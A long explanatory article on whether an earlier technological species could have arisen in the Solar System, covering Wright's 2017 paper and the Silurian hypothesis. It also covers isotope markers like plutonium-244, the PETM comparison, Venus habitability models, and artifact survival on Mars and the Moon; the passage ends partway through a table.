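# Prior indigenous technological species: could an earlier civilization have arisen in the Solar System, and would we know?

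## What did Wright ask, and why suppose that alien technology might be local?

A prior indigenous technological species is one that arose in the Solar System before humans, built detectable technology or travelled in space, and is no longer here. Nobody has found a trace of one. The astronomer Jason Wright, whose research includes SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), named the idea in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, published in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* in 2017. He asked whether such a species could have lived on the early Earth, or on Venus, Mars or some smaller body, and left something we could still find.

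Some of the press coverage lost Wright's exact wording. He means species native to the Solar System that "produce technosignatures and/or were spacefaring, and are currently extinct or otherwise absent". The "and/or" includes a species that never left its home planet, provided that it produced detectable technology there, and "otherwise absent" includes one that left the Solar System. Because "indigenous" refers to the whole Solar System, a species from Earth whose only surviving relics are on the Moon would count. The species also doesn't need a separate origin of life. Impacts can throw rocks carrying microbes from one planet to another, and Wright allows that all life in the Solar System may share one ancestry. The definition excludes species that are still here. When HuffPost (2017) asked him whether any might be, he answered that for large technological civilizations the matter seems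 "pretty case closed".

A technosignature is any observable trace of technology. The SETI astronomer Jill Tarter coined the word in 2007 by analogy with "biosignature", a sign of life such as oxygen in a planet's atmosphere. Wright and Tarter later served together on a committee on terminology. In *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature*, Wright, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) define a technosignature as any sign of technology that is not also a biosignature. They define technology as the physical result of deliberate engineering, but acknowledge that the boundary is not sharp (a beaver's dam is an awkward case). Wright's examples for HuffPost were a radio transmitter and the Empire State Building. After millions of years, the candidates are less conspicuous: a mine, a buried wall, a synthetic chemical, or an isotope ratio that nature does not produce.

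### The assumption in artifact searches

Most SETI researchers look for signals from the stars, but a few look for artifacts, meaning physical objects or structures, in the Solar System. Ronald Bracewell proposed this approach in 1960, a year after Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening for interstellar radio signals, but few people have pursued it. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (Haqq-Misra, Ashtari and colleagues, 2022) lists only a handful of searches, in which astronomers looked for objects at gravitationally stable points in space, searched some images of the Moon, pointed radio telescopes at the interstellar object 'Oumuamua and checked sky surveys for unusual flashes.

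Wright noticed that people who write about such searches nearly always assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the maker came from another star. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), for example, begin *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* by asking whether extraterrestrials elsewhere in the galaxy might try to observe humanity. They reason that humans who found an Earth-like planet around a nearby star might well send a probe to it, so others may have done the same, and their technology could be in the Solar System unnoticed. The inference is sound, but they assume from the start that the maker lives at another star, and they do not consider a maker from Mars or Earth.

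Whether the makers were visitors or natives affects what to look for. Visitors might have left monitoring stations or beacons, which much of the literature imagines. A native species would have built for other purposes. Wright suggests asteroid mines and settlements, which would have fallen into disrepair once nobody maintained them. A search for transmissions or waste heat would miss these remains.

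### The argument for a local maker

Wright notes that even the nearest star system is at least 100,000 times as far away as our neighbouring planets and moons, that the ingredients of life and the conditions for it are common here, and that one planet certainly hosts complex life. He concludes that if somebody finds an artifact here, it is "perhaps" more likely that its makers were local than that a species crossed interstellar space to leave it. He then makes the weaker claim that the relative probabilities are at the very least unclear.

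The distance figure holds for the inner Solar System. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is about 268,000 times as far away as the Sun, so anything within about 2.7 Earth–Sun distances, including the Moon, Venus and Mars, is at least 100,000 times closer. Neptune, at 30 such distances, is only about 9,000 times closer, but that is a minor objection. A more serious one is that proximity is only one factor in the odds. The galaxy has vastly more planets than the Solar System, and each is a possible home for a visitor.

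Wright offers no formula, but a crude one shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that $n$ worlds in the Solar System and $N$ worlds elsewhere in the galaxy could have produced a technological species, each with the same chance $p$. Let $g$ be the chance that a native species leaves a durable artifact somewhere in the Solar System, and $f$ the chance that a species from elsewhere gets one here. The expected number of native species with artifacts here is $npg$, the expected number of visiting ones is $Npf$, and the odds in favour of a local maker are

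$$\frac{npg}{Npf}=\frac{ng}{Nf}.$$

The unknown $p$ cancels out. If, for illustration, there are three local worlds (Earth, Venus and Mars), a billion elsewhere, and $g=1$, a local maker is more likely than a foreign one only if fewer than about one foreign species in 330 million ever gets hardware to the Solar System.

Whether that counts against Wright depends on $f$. Humanity has five spacecraft on their way out of the Solar System, and the chance that any of them ends up in a particular planetary system is far below one in 330 million. If other species do no better, a local maker is far more likely than visitors. If instead some species builds probes that copy themselves at every stop, its machines could reach nearly every system in the galaxy. For that species $f$ is close to one, and visitors are far more likely. The answer therefore depends on how often any species crosses between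 the stars, and nobody knows that either.

Giving every world the same $p$ also understates Earth's chances relative to the others, which is why Wright's point about complex life matters. Earth has had complex life for some 540 million years, and nobody knows what share of the billion other worlds ever developed it. If the share is one in a million, only a thousand of those worlds are serious candidates, and Earth alone is a likelier source than all of them together unless more than one foreign species in a thousand gets technology to the Solar System.

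The time available favors the opposite conclusion. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite an estimate that 75% of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun, though another estimate, for nearby Sun-like stars, is only 53%. They also calculate that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in a million years, and so could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed. This shows that there was time for such journeys, but it is not evidence that any took place.

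Interstellar travel also makes it harder to land an artifact intact, which favours a local origin. Lazio (2026), in *Technosignatures in the Solar System*, points out that a 10-kilogram object arriving from interstellar space at 50 kilometres per second carries as much energy as about three tonnes of TNT. Unless it can brake, it makes a crater. A visitor's intact artifact on a planetary surface therefore implies a machine that still worked after a voyage of thousands of years or more. A native species would not need such a durable machine. Humans have already left hardware on the Moon and Mars, but have never sent anything as far as another star.

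None of this gives a probability for either side. Wright's weaker claim still holds, and it is enough for his purpose, because it means that nobody who found an artifact could simply assume it came from another star. Determining the artifact's origin might be hard. Vidal and colleagues suggest that isotope ratios could show whether an object's material comes from the Solar System, which would help, but a visiting machine could also have made the object from local ore.

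### Where would such a species have gone?

Wright treats why the species is no longer here as a side issue, which he needs to explain only well enough to make the idea plausible. His first candidate is a cataclysm, either natural, such as a large asteroid impact, or self-inflicted, such as a global climate catastrophe. That explanation is plausible enough for a species living on one planet.

A species with settlements on several worlds is harder to wipe out, because if an impact hits one world, survivors on the others can resettle it. According to Wright, extinction would take many cataclysms close together (he mentions a swarm of comets and interplanetary warfare) or a single event that reaches the whole Solar System, such as a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst. If the settlements were never self-sufficient, though, they would have died out when supplies from home stopped.

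Wright also suggests quieter endings, in which the species may have died out, permanently lost its technology, or left the Solar System for good. He notes that the last of these risks the "monocultural fallacy", the mistake of treating a whole species as if all its members would make the same choice. In an interview for Vice's *Our World Sucks, So I Asked an Alien Expert*, he said it seemed "strange and unlikely" to him that they would all just get up and leave.

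A species that spread farther could have left traces in more places, but its disappearance would be harder to explain. The most plausible case is probably a species whose outposts depended on its home planet. It would have left mines or bases on other worlds, and a single disaster could still have wiped it out. Humanity is at roughly that stage now, with machines on other worlds but no settlement that could survive without Earth.

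### Precursors

Wright notes that the idea that humans are not the first or only technological species in the Solar System is very old, and most of his examples concern living neighbours. Lucian of Samosata put intelligent creatures on the Moon in his second-century satire *True History*, and Voltaire put some on Saturn in his satire *Micromégas* (1752). In 1895 Percival Lowell seriously proposed that there were Martians. Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan speculated that the moons of Mars might be artificial. (Wright cites this as a recent case, from 1998, but that is a reprint of a 1966 book.) In 2012 Avi Loeb and Edwin Turner proposed looking for city lights on bodies in the Kuiper Belt, the region of small icy objects beyond Neptune.

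Wright calls discussion of an extinct technological species "perhaps entirely absent" from the recent peer-reviewed literature. He finds this odd, since an extinct species is much harder to exclude than a living one. Robotic spacecraft have made it very unlikely that Mars has an inhabited city today, but they have done far less to rule out one in the past. Others were also considering the question for Earth, and Wright refers readers to a 2012 paper by the physicist Paul Davies and to work then in preparation by Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank, who soon published it as the Silurian hypothesis.

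### Reception

The paper was popular with the press, but some coverage misrepresented it. Coast to Coast AM's *Scientist Argues for 'Ancient Aliens'* got Wright's name wrong, crediting "James Wright" with the theory that technologically advanced extraterrestrials may once have inhabited Earth, Mars and Venus. Wright tried to correct the misunderstanding. "There is zero evidence for any prior indigenous technological civilisations," he told Gizmodo, and Universe Today's *Where Should We Look For Ancient Civilizations in the Solar System?* carried much the same statement. He also told Gizmodo that his idea was "quite the opposite" of the ancient-astronaut story, in which visitors helped early humans with their engineering. Astronomers use "ancient" to mean billions of years ago, rather than the thousands historians have in mind, and the species Wright discussed would have vanished long before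 humans existed.

Other scientists were polite but doubtful. The Harvard physicist Paul Horowitz liked Wright's paper but thought such a species was highly unlikely, though not impossible, and that finding evidence of one was even less likely. His views are reported in NBC News Clone's *Did Intelligent Space Aliens Once Live in Our Solar System?*, a rewritten copy of a 2017 NBC News article.

The sharpest criticism came from Jason Colavito, who writes about pop culture, science and history, including ancient-astronaut claims. He conceded that the paper is mostly accurate and that its conclusions seem to follow from its premises. But he called it "speculation masquerading as science", an elaborate game of "what if" with no data, on a subject that the press would predictably misreport. He also disputed Wright's claim that extinct species of this kind are rare in science fiction, citing H. P.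 Lovecraft and the film *Alien*. This objection only partly succeeds, because Wright was talking about species native to the Solar System. Lovecraft's builders in *At the Mountains of Madness* come to Earth from the stars, and the dead pilot in *Alien* is found outside the Solar System.

One of Colavito's readers answered his main charge in the comments, saying that the paper offers no evidence for such a species because that is not what it is about. Wright had told Gizmodo that he was asking whether people have completely ruled out the possibility or could have overlooked something, and, if something does turn up, how likely it is that its makers were local. The first question is about how much we can rule out using the evidence that already exists in rocks and spacecraft images. It has an answer, at least in principle, even if no such species ever lived. Colavito is also a little unfair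 in saying that Wright offers no specific programme of research, because the paper ends with a list of things to work out, including how long an unpowered object can stay in a safe orbit and how long a buried structure can survive impacts. He is right, however, that Wright did none of those calculations. The paper also doesn't estimate how likely it is that such a species existed.

### The idea since 2017

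Within two years, the field's definitions included Wright's species. In *Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches*, Sheikh (2019) sets out nine criteria for comparing kinds of search, such as cost, ambiguity and how long the trace lasts. She defines a Solar System artifact as a non-human technological object, substance, pattern or process within the Solar System, and explicitly includes the work of both visitors and prior indigenous technological species. The 2018 committee defines "extraterrestrial", for SETI purposes, as life or technology "not originating recently on Earth", which would also include a machine built on Earth a hundred million years ago.

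Papers use the idea less consistently. Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, give it as one reason for searching images of planetary surfaces, and note that nobody has yet found even a candidate. Lazio bases his case on probes from other civilizations and cites Wright only on how long artifacts survive. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) is likewise about technological dust that drifts in from other stars and settles on the Moon.

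Wright's textbook, *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence: Theory and Practice*, came out in January 2026. The bookseller Abbey's gives an outline in which the chapter on Solar System technosignatures has three headings: Bracewell probes (probes from other stars), detectability and modern methods. No heading in the outline mentions a native species. This is weak evidence that Wright has dropped the idea, since the outline looks like an early plan (one item begins with "Perhaps") and a broader heading could cover the topic.

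## If it lived on Earth, what would be left in the rocks?

Earth preserves evidence poorly, and Wright gives rough figures for how long it lasts. Organic material can rot away in weeks. Weathering destroys most exposed rock and metal within centuries to millennia, and even the Great Pyramids might last only tens of thousands of years. Tar, ice and dry caves can protect smaller objects for about as long. Mining leaves a more durable trace. If a species dug up much of the world's coal or iron, geologists could recognize the depleted deposits for perhaps millions of years. Over hundreds of millions to billions of years, though, plate tectonics carries almost all of the crust, and whatever is on it, into the Earth's interior.

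Fossils and amber can survive for hundreds of millions of years, but only in a small fraction of places. Even a skeleton would not show whether a species was technological, since nobody knows how to judge intelligence reliably from bones. Wright is more hopeful about nuclear technology, because its radioactive products decay into stable isotopes in proportions that nature does not normally produce. He thinks these might remain obvious "essentially forever".

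Wright also argues that an intelligent species from Earth should be less than about 540 million years old, because complex life has been common only since the Cambrian explosion. Older fossils show much simpler organisms, such as single cells and their colonies. He notes a few possible exceptions. Colonies of single cells might have been organized well enough to work like a nervous system. Complex life might also have flourished earlier, either before the fossil record is reliable or in forms that rarely fossilized. A catastrophe could then have killed everything except a few microbes, which perhaps survived on a rock that an impact threw into space. No evidence supports any of these possibilities, but they are hard to exclude because so few rocks of that age remain.

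### The Silurian hypothesis

*The Silurian Hypothesis* (Schmidt and Frank, 2018) examines Earth in much more detail. Schmidt is a climate scientist at NASA, and Frank is an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester. They named the idea after a 1970 *Doctor Who* episode about a buried race of intelligent reptiles, though they said they don't believe such reptiles existed. They were interested partly because of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy and which people usually apply as if Earth had produced only one.

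"The Silurian Hypothesis" defines an industrial civilization as one that harnesses external sources of energy on a global scale. It considers the period from about 400 million years ago, when complex life became established on land, to about 4 million years ago. This leaves out sophisticated societies without industry, and probably any that lived only in the ocean. The need for fuel might narrow the period further, because the paper estimates that there has been enough fossil carbon for an industry like ours only since the Carboniferous, 300 to 350 million years ago.

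The limit is 4 million years because objects and bodies survive poorly. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is only about 1.8 million years old. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth today, and geologists can examine a far smaller fraction of older ground in cliffs, mines and boreholes, so they would seldom find the remains of a city. Complex objects are rare even from recent times. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek geared device from about 205 BCE, has no known equal until the Renaissance.

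Fossils of the species itself would be scarce too. In Scientific American's *Could an Industrial Prehuman Civilization Have Existed on Earth before Ours?*, Schmidt roughly estimates one dinosaur fossil for every 10,000 years. At that rate, a period as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, about 300,000 years, would yield about 30 fossils across all the dinosaur species then alive, and three hundred years of industry would most likely yield none.

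The 4-million-year limit does not apply to chemical traces, which can spread over the whole planet and last much longer. Vidal and colleagues list plastics, pollutants and isotopes as things to look for "in this 4 Ma window", which could suggest that the limit applies to them too. Schmidt and Frank propose looking for such traces in rocks older than 4 million years, because little else survives that long.

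Plate tectonics constantly recycles the sea floor, so none of it is older than about 170 million years. For more than half of the period that Schmidt and Frank consider, geologists can look for chemical traces only in rocks that survive on the continents, where the record is patchier.

### What the layer would contain

Schmidt and Frank use the only available example, the Anthropocene layer, to work out what an earlier industry might have left. This layer is the thin band of sediment that will record human industry.

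A civilization that burned fossil fuels would change the ratio of carbon isotopes in the rocks. Living things take up carbon-12 slightly more readily than carbon-13, so coal, oil and gas, which formed from dead organisms, contain relatively little carbon-13. Burning them lowers the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 in the air and sea, and therefore in the shells and sediments that form at the time. Geologists call a sudden shift in this ratio a carbon isotope excursion and measure it in parts per thousand (‰). When Schmidt and Frank wrote, humans had released over half a trillion tonnes of fossil carbon, and the ratio had fallen by about 1‰.

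Fertilizer has also changed the ratio of nitrogen isotopes, even in sediments far from civilization. Human activity now releases more lead, chromium, gold and platinum-group metals than natural processes do, which will leave a spike in coastal mud. The fossils will change abruptly as many species disappear and rats, mice and cats turn up almost everywhere.

Plastics and other synthetic materials would be better evidence because they don't occur naturally, but it is hard to know whether they last long enough. Plastic breaks down mainly through exposure to sunlight, so particles degrade much more slowly once they are buried on the sea floor, and Schmidt and Frank think they have a high potential to survive for very long periods. This is an extrapolation, because plastics have been mass-produced for only some 75 years. Polychlorinated biphenyls, a family of industrial pollutants, last for many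 hundreds of years in river mud, which is still far short of millions of years.

Some natural molecules, such as leaf waxes and steroids, survive for many millions of years, and a synthetic equivalent might be recognizable by its shape. Many organic molecules have two mirror-image forms. Living things make almost only one of them, while most industrial methods make both. But Vidal and colleagues warn that a mixture could also have a natural cause.

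All this would take up very little rock. Ocean sediment of this age accumulated at a few centimetres per thousand years at best. At 3 centimetres, 300 years of industry leaves

$$3\ \text{cm} \times \frac{300}{1000} = 0.9\ \text{cm}.$$

Burrowing animals would smear this out, and Schmidt and Frank expect a section a few centimetres thick. Vidal and colleagues suggest that so thin a layer could explain why nobody has noticed an earlier one. This is only partly convincing, because geologists found and identified the clay left by the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which is also only about a centimetre thick in places. The carbon excursion should also be much thicker than the industrial layer, because the sea takes a long time to recover from a large release of carbon. One ancient disturbance of this kind, discussed below, lasted 100,000 to 200,000 years, which at the same rate would leave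 3 to 6 metres of sediment. Geologists would probably notice that much sediment, but they could easily get the cause wrong.

### Plutonium and curium

Two radioactive isotopes might identify the cause. Most products of nuclear technology decay too quickly to be of use here, but plutonium-244 has a half-life of 80.8 million years and curium-247 one of about 15 million. If somebody had laid them down at the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM), an abrupt natural warming 56 million years ago, the fractions left today would be

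$$2^{-56/80.8}\approx 0.62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{-56/15}\approx 0.08.$$

About 62% of the plutonium and about 8% of the curium would remain. After 400 million years, 3% of the plutonium would be left, but practically none of the curium.

Schmidt and Frank have a nuclear war in mind. A species that used nuclear energy only peacefully could run power stations for centuries and leave hardly any plutonium-244. Armstrong, Brant and colleagues (2016) explain in *Anthropogenic plutonium-244 in the environment* that a nucleus of plutonium-242 must absorb two neutrons to become plutonium-244. The second must arrive before the intermediate isotope decays, and its half-life is only about five hours. This takes an extremely high density of neutrons, which occurs in thermonuclear explosions and a few special reactors but not typically in the reactors that generate electricity or make weapons material.

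Schmidt and Frank also wrote that plutonium-244 has no known natural source outside supernovae. Some of this natural plutonium reaches the Earth. Wallner and colleagues (2021), in *60Fe and 244Pu deposited on Earth constrain the r-process yields*, found it in a piece of Pacific Ocean crust that had grown over the last 10 million years. Such crusts grow only a few millimetres per million years. Wang, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *r-Process Radioisotopes from Near-Earth Supernovae and Kilonovae*, report about 180 natural atoms and describe how Wallner's team distinguished them from bomb fallout, which also contains plutonium-239, 240 and 241. These three isotopes decay much faster than plutonium-244. Their proportions stayed roughly the same with depth, as expected of modern contamination, but the deeper layers held too much plutonium-244 for it all to have come from fallout.

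So a few atoms of plutonium-244 in old rock are no longer a sign of technology. But the natural supply is tiny. The physicist Dominik Koll, whose team measured another Pacific crust, says in *The missing curium* that only 0.06 grams fell on the whole Earth in a million years. The fluxes that Wang and colleagues report imply more, up to about 2 grams.

Nuclear testing produced far more than that. Armstrong and colleagues give the ratio in global fallout as 5.7 atoms of plutonium-244 for every 100,000 of plutonium-239. If atmospheric tests scattered roughly three tonnes of plutonium-239, they also scattered some 170 grams of plutonium-244. That is at least 80 times the natural supply over a million years, and it fell within a few decades. If the tests had taken place at the PETM, about 100 grams would remain today, or some 50,000 atoms under each square centimetre of the Earth's surface if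 it had spread evenly. Koll's instruments work with handfuls of atoms. Plutonium-244 is therefore still a usable marker despite the new measurements, provided that researchers look for a sharp spike and don't treat every trace of it as artificial.

Curium-247 could help confirm such a spike. Koll's team searched for it in their crust and found only traces from nuclear weapons tests. They concluded that the natural plutonium came from a rare event more than 100 million years ago, such as a collision of neutron stars, and that any curium made with it had decayed away. Curium-247 has had no detectable natural background for at least the last 10 million years. An ancient layer with both isotopes would be hard to explain without nuclear weapons or a nearby cosmic explosion. Vidal and colleagues also propose iodine-129, a by-product of nuclear testing with a similar half-life, but Wang and colleagues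 note that it has a measurable natural background.

### The reactor at Oklo

In 1972 scientists found that uranium ore from Oklo, in Gabon, contained unusually little uranium-235, the isotope that reactors consume. The ore resembled spent nuclear fuel, and Vidal and colleagues recall that this led to some speculation about an ancient civilization. In fact, a natural chain reaction had consumed the missing uranium-235 about two billion years ago, when water seeping through the ore slowed the neutrons enough to sustain the reaction.

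This was possible only because it happened so long ago. Uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so its share has fallen from nearly 4% two billion years ago, similar to the fuel in many modern power stations, to 0.7% today. Vidal and colleagues credit Paul Davies with the observation that a much younger reactor of this kind could *not* be natural. Depleted ore that had reacted 100 million years ago, when the share was about 0.8%, would be hard to explain as natural. Oklo therefore qualifies Wright's optimism about isotope ratios. They can last for billions of years, but an investigator also needs to know when the reaction took place to judge whether it was natural.

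### Could the PETM pass for industry?

The PETM warming is the best-known event that resembles the changes humans are causing. The table compares the two, using Schmidt and Frank's figures. The human column is as of 2018, and the changes have continued since.

| | PETM | Human industry, as of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in carbon-13 ratio | more than 3‰ | about 1‰ |
| Warming | 5–7°C | about 1°C |
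| Release of carbon | perhaps less than 5,000 years | under 300 years |
| Length of whole event | 100,000–200,000 years | unknown |
| Ocean carbonate | less preserved | dissolution expected as the sea acidifies |
| Metals | spikes in vanadium, zinc, molybdenum and chromium | spikes in lead, chromium, gold and others |
| Animals | 30–50% of bottom-dwelling foraminifera (shelled single-celled organisms) die out; mammals and lizards spread in North America | extinctions; rats, mice and cats spread worldwide |

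Schmidt and Frank conclude that almost all the changes at the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM) have the same sign as the signal they expect from humans, and a comparable size. Whether the sizes turn out to be comparable depends on what humans do next, since the warming so far is a fraction of the PETM's. The similarity in the kinds of change is more important, because a large release of carbon from living matter warms the planet whatever released it, and the warming then affects rainfall, erosion, oxygen in the sea and the survival of species.

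Speed may not be enough to distinguish an industrial carbon release from a natural one. Humans are releasing carbon much faster than it seems to have been released during the PETM, but 300 years leaves only about 1 centimetre of sediment, and burrowing can blur an interval that short. Dating methods also tend to assume steady sedimentation, which is least likely during an upheaval. Schmidt and Frank doubt that geologists could recognize an onset of a few centuries, so an event that seems to have taken thousands of years to begin might have begun faster.

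The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM) probably had a natural cause. Magma was intruding into sediments rich in organic matter around the North Atlantic at about the right time, and its heat could have released their carbon. At least five smaller warmings with similar carbon excursions followed in the next six million years, and several episodes in the Cretaceous and Jurassic left much of the ocean without oxygen. A recurring natural process is a much simpler explanation for the Eocene series than half a dozen civilizations rising and collapsing in quick succession without leaving any clearer trace.

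### Markers that are common and markers that are unique

Schmidt and Frank face a trade-off between traces that are likely and traces that would be conclusive. We could reasonably expect an industrial species to cause a fall in carbon-13 by burning fossil fuels, because they are such a concentrated source of energy, but volcanoes can cause one too. Plastics or synthetic steroids would be decisive, but they come from the particular path that human technology took, and another species might never have made them. Even the fall in carbon-13 is uncertain, since a species could have relied on sunlight, rivers or geothermal heat instead.

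They propose looking for many changes at once, which Schmidt calls a "multifactor signature" in the Scientific American article. Finding many changes isn't enough to identify a civilization, because the PETM also has many, and warming can explain most of them together. The useful combinations are those with no common natural cause, such as a carbon excursion in the same centimetre of rock as a spike of plutonium-244.

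A long-lived civilization may leave a fainter signal than a short-lived one. Schmidt and Frank point out that a civilization could last only by becoming more sustainable, and that a more sustainable society leaves less behind each year. Suppose that a species polluted at 1% of our rate for 30,000 years. It would release as much in total as we do in 300 years, but the pollution would be spread through 90 centimetres of sediment instead of 0.9, at a hundredth of the concentration, and might be almost undetectable. The problem is smaller if the species first went through a wasteful phase, as humans have, because that phase would leave its own layer however clean the later millennia were.

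Someone could invent a civilization to fit almost any odd rock layer, because they would be so free to imagine what it did or did not do. Schmidt and Frank warn that the result would be "basically unfalsifiable". They say that nobody should propose a civilization as the cause of an event without positive evidence for it, and that a lack of other explanations does not count as evidence. They strongly doubt that an earlier civilization existed.

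### Would geologists have noticed?

Wright disagrees with Schmidt and Frank here more than their friendly references to each other suggest. Wright argues that humanity has already left an unambiguous geological record, and that an earlier species with a similar effect would "probably have been noticed". He worries that people might mistake the traces for natural ones, but only if the traces are around a billion years old. Schmidt and Frank's comparison shows that the same mistake is possible with traces 56 million years old. Wright is probably right that geologists would notice the layer, but he is less convincing if he means that they would recognize it as the work of a species. That would depend on someone finding one of the unusual markers in it.

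Jan Zalasiewicz, a geologist at the University of Leicester who studies the Anthropocene and co-wrote a 2025 book on the fossils that technology will leave, thinks an earlier industrial civilization would be easy to recognize. He calls the hypothesis "wonderful", but he told Paddison that Schmidt and Frank underestimate both how much humans have transformed the planet and how well fossilization works (*If another advanced civilization lived on Earth before us, would we know?*, CNN, July 2026). He would not rule out dinosaurs that sang arias, but he is comfortable ruling out an earlier civilization that built cities, smelted metal and threw away waste on our scale.

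Zalasiewicz's objection somewhat weakens the argument from dinosaur fossils. A dinosaur could leave only one skeleton, while an industrial species makes vast numbers of bricks, bottles and pieces of concrete, many of them tougher than bone, and scatters them well beyond its cities. Finding just a few would settle the question. In 2018 he had told Scientific American that any given city has very little chance of lasting tens of millions of years, since rising ground such as San Francisco's erodes away and only sinking ground such as New Orleans's gets buried. That is compatible with his objection, because rubble can survive where a city does not. But his confidence is an expert's judgement, given to a reporter without a calculation of how many objects should survive or how many of them geologists should have found by now. The objection is also much stronger for a civilization that lasted and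 spread as ours has than for a small or brief one.

Schmidt and Frank called for studies of how long industrial by-products last in ocean sediment, and for a new search for chemical anomalies in the layers around the ancient events. Paddison reports that no one appears to have taken up these proposals, and no geologist seems to have published a test of the hypothesis between 2019 and 2026. The plutonium searches come closest to a test, though they were designed to study exploding stars. The deep-sea samples that Wang and colleagues list go back at most 25 million years, less than halfway to the PETM.

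## Where else could traces survive, and how much has been searched?

No other world in the Solar System has Earth's combination of rain, rivers and plate tectonics, so a relic could last much longer elsewhere. But the worlds that preserve relics best are not the ones where a technological species could most plausibly have arisen.

### Venus

The surface of Venus is now at about 750 kelvin (477°C), under 92 times Earth's air pressure. Wright's case for a Venusian species depends on Venus having once been milder, with liquid water, and planetary scientists still disagree about whether it was. The ratio of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) to ordinary hydrogen is 100 to 150 times as high in Venus's atmosphere as in Earth's. Because ordinary hydrogen escapes into space more easily, this suggests that Venus has lost a lot of water, but that water may always have been steam.

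The case for oceans on Venus rests mainly on climate models. In *Was Venus the First Habitable World of our Solar System?* (2016), Way and colleagues simulated the planet with a shallow ocean and its present slow rotation, one turn every 243 days. In the model, thick clouds formed on the day side and reflected enough sunlight to keep Venus habitable until at least 715 million years ago. In *Venusian Habitable Climate Scenarios* (2020), Way and Anthony Del Genio argued that such conditions could have lasted nearly 3 billion years.

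Those simulations start with an ocean already in place. Turbet, Bolmont and colleagues (2021), in *Day-night cloud asymmetry prevents early oceans on Venus but not on Earth*, started earlier, when the young planet was so hot that all its water was steam. In their model the clouds formed on the night side, where they had no sunlight to reflect and only trapped heat, so the steam never condensed. The two results are compatible, because an ocean might have kept Venus cool once it existed but might never have formed on a planet that began hot. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026), a review that agrees with Turbet, calls the molten stage inevitable for a rocky planet. That favours the hot start but doesn't settle whether Venus ever had an ocean. Krissansen-Totton and colleagues (2021), in *Was Venus Ever Habitable?*, modelled the planet from its molten stage to the present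 and found that the known facts fit histories both with and without an ocean, including one with an ocean about 100 metres deep as late as a billion years ago.

Constantinou, Shorttle and Rimmer (2024), in *A dry Venusian interior constrained by atmospheric chemistry*, looked for evidence of a past ocean in Venus's present atmosphere. Chemical reactions there constantly destroy water, carbon dioxide and carbonyl sulphide. For the atmosphere to stay as it is, volcanoes must replace all three in the right proportions, and they calculate that the volcanic gas can be at most 6% water. This implies that the interior is very dry. They conclude that Venus lost its water while still molten and has never had an ocean.

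This is the best evidence so far against a habitable Venus, but it assumes that the atmosphere is in balance and that a once-wet planet would still be wet inside. In support of the second assumption, Constantinou and colleagues estimate that volcanoes could have released at most 0.4 of an Earth ocean in 3 billion years, less than half of what a temperate Venus probably held. The argument is therefore weaker if Venus started with little water.

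A Venus like that would probably not have stayed habitable for long. On Earth, carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and reacts with rock, which offsets what volcanoes emit. White-Gianella and Krissansen-Totton (2026), in *Carbon Cycle Imbalances on Arid Terrestrial Planets with Implications for Venus*, calculate that a planet with less than about 20–50% of Earth's ocean gets too little rain for this, so the gas builds up and the planet overheats. The Venus-like planets they modeled overheated after 0.6 to 1.1 billion years on average, depending on how water returned to the interior. Earth took nearly 4 billion years to produce abundant complex life. Nobody knows whether that is typical, but evolution on a dry Venus would have needed to be about four to seven times faster just to reach the same stage. This makes Venus a weaker candidate than it was when Wright wrote, although data from the spacecraft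 due there in the early 2030s could change that.

Even if a species did live on Venus, its traces have probably not survived. Byrne, Guimond and colleagues (2026) report in *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* that Venus has fewer than 1,000 impact craters, which gives its surface an average age of roughly 750 million years. Either lava flooded most of the planet in one relatively short episode, or steady volcanism has been covering it gradually. The acidic air would also corrode anything the lava missed. As Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out, searching a surface can only tell us about the time since that surface formed, so finding no traces on Venus today would not be evidence about its first 3 billion years.

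### Mars

Mars has kept far more of its early surface. Rivers fed by rain probably cut some of its valleys, and lakes left sediment in some of its craters. Wright ranks it as perhaps the most likely home for a prior species after Earth. Time is again the difficulty. Byrne and colleagues date the start of the planet's latest geological era to about 3 billion years ago, and most of its geological activity came earlier. A species that depended on rain and rivers would have had perhaps 1.5 billion years to evolve, and its ruins would now be about 3 billion years old.

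Few exposed objects could last that long, even on a quiet planet. Wind and dust wear them down, and weathering and erosion are still steadily reshaping the surface of Mars, according to *The breakup of Martian boulders* (Physics Today, 2013). Wright suggests that dust might bury a large structure and protect it from everything except big impacts. He therefore doesn't expect ruins to be obvious from orbital pictures or rovers' shallow probing.

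### The Moon and the asteroids

Wright even mentions asteroids as places where intelligence might have arisen, which is hard to believe of small, airless bodies. Asteroids and the Moon matter more as places where a species from elsewhere could have left artifacts. They have no wind or rain, but small meteorites constantly strike their surfaces, and larger ones hit occasionally.

Boulders indicate roughly how long an exposed object survives on the Moon's surface. An impact throws boulders onto the rim of the crater it digs, and they break down over time, so older craters should have fewer left. Basilevsky, Head and Horz (2013), in *Survival times of meter-sized boulders on the surface of the Moon*, counted boulders at least 2 metres across around twelve lunar craters between 2 and 300 million years old. Half the boulders were gone after 40 to 80 million years, and 99% after 150 to 300 million.

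Basilevsky, Head and colleagues later used the orbits of some 393,000 asteroids to estimate how often and how fast meteorites hit other bodies (*Survival times of meter-sized rock boulders on the surface of airless bodies*). The last column below multiplies their ratios by the lunar figure.

| Body | Survival relative to the Moon | Time for half to disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan asteroids (which share Jupiter's orbit) | 10 | 400–800 million years |
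| Mercury | 2 | 80–160 million years |
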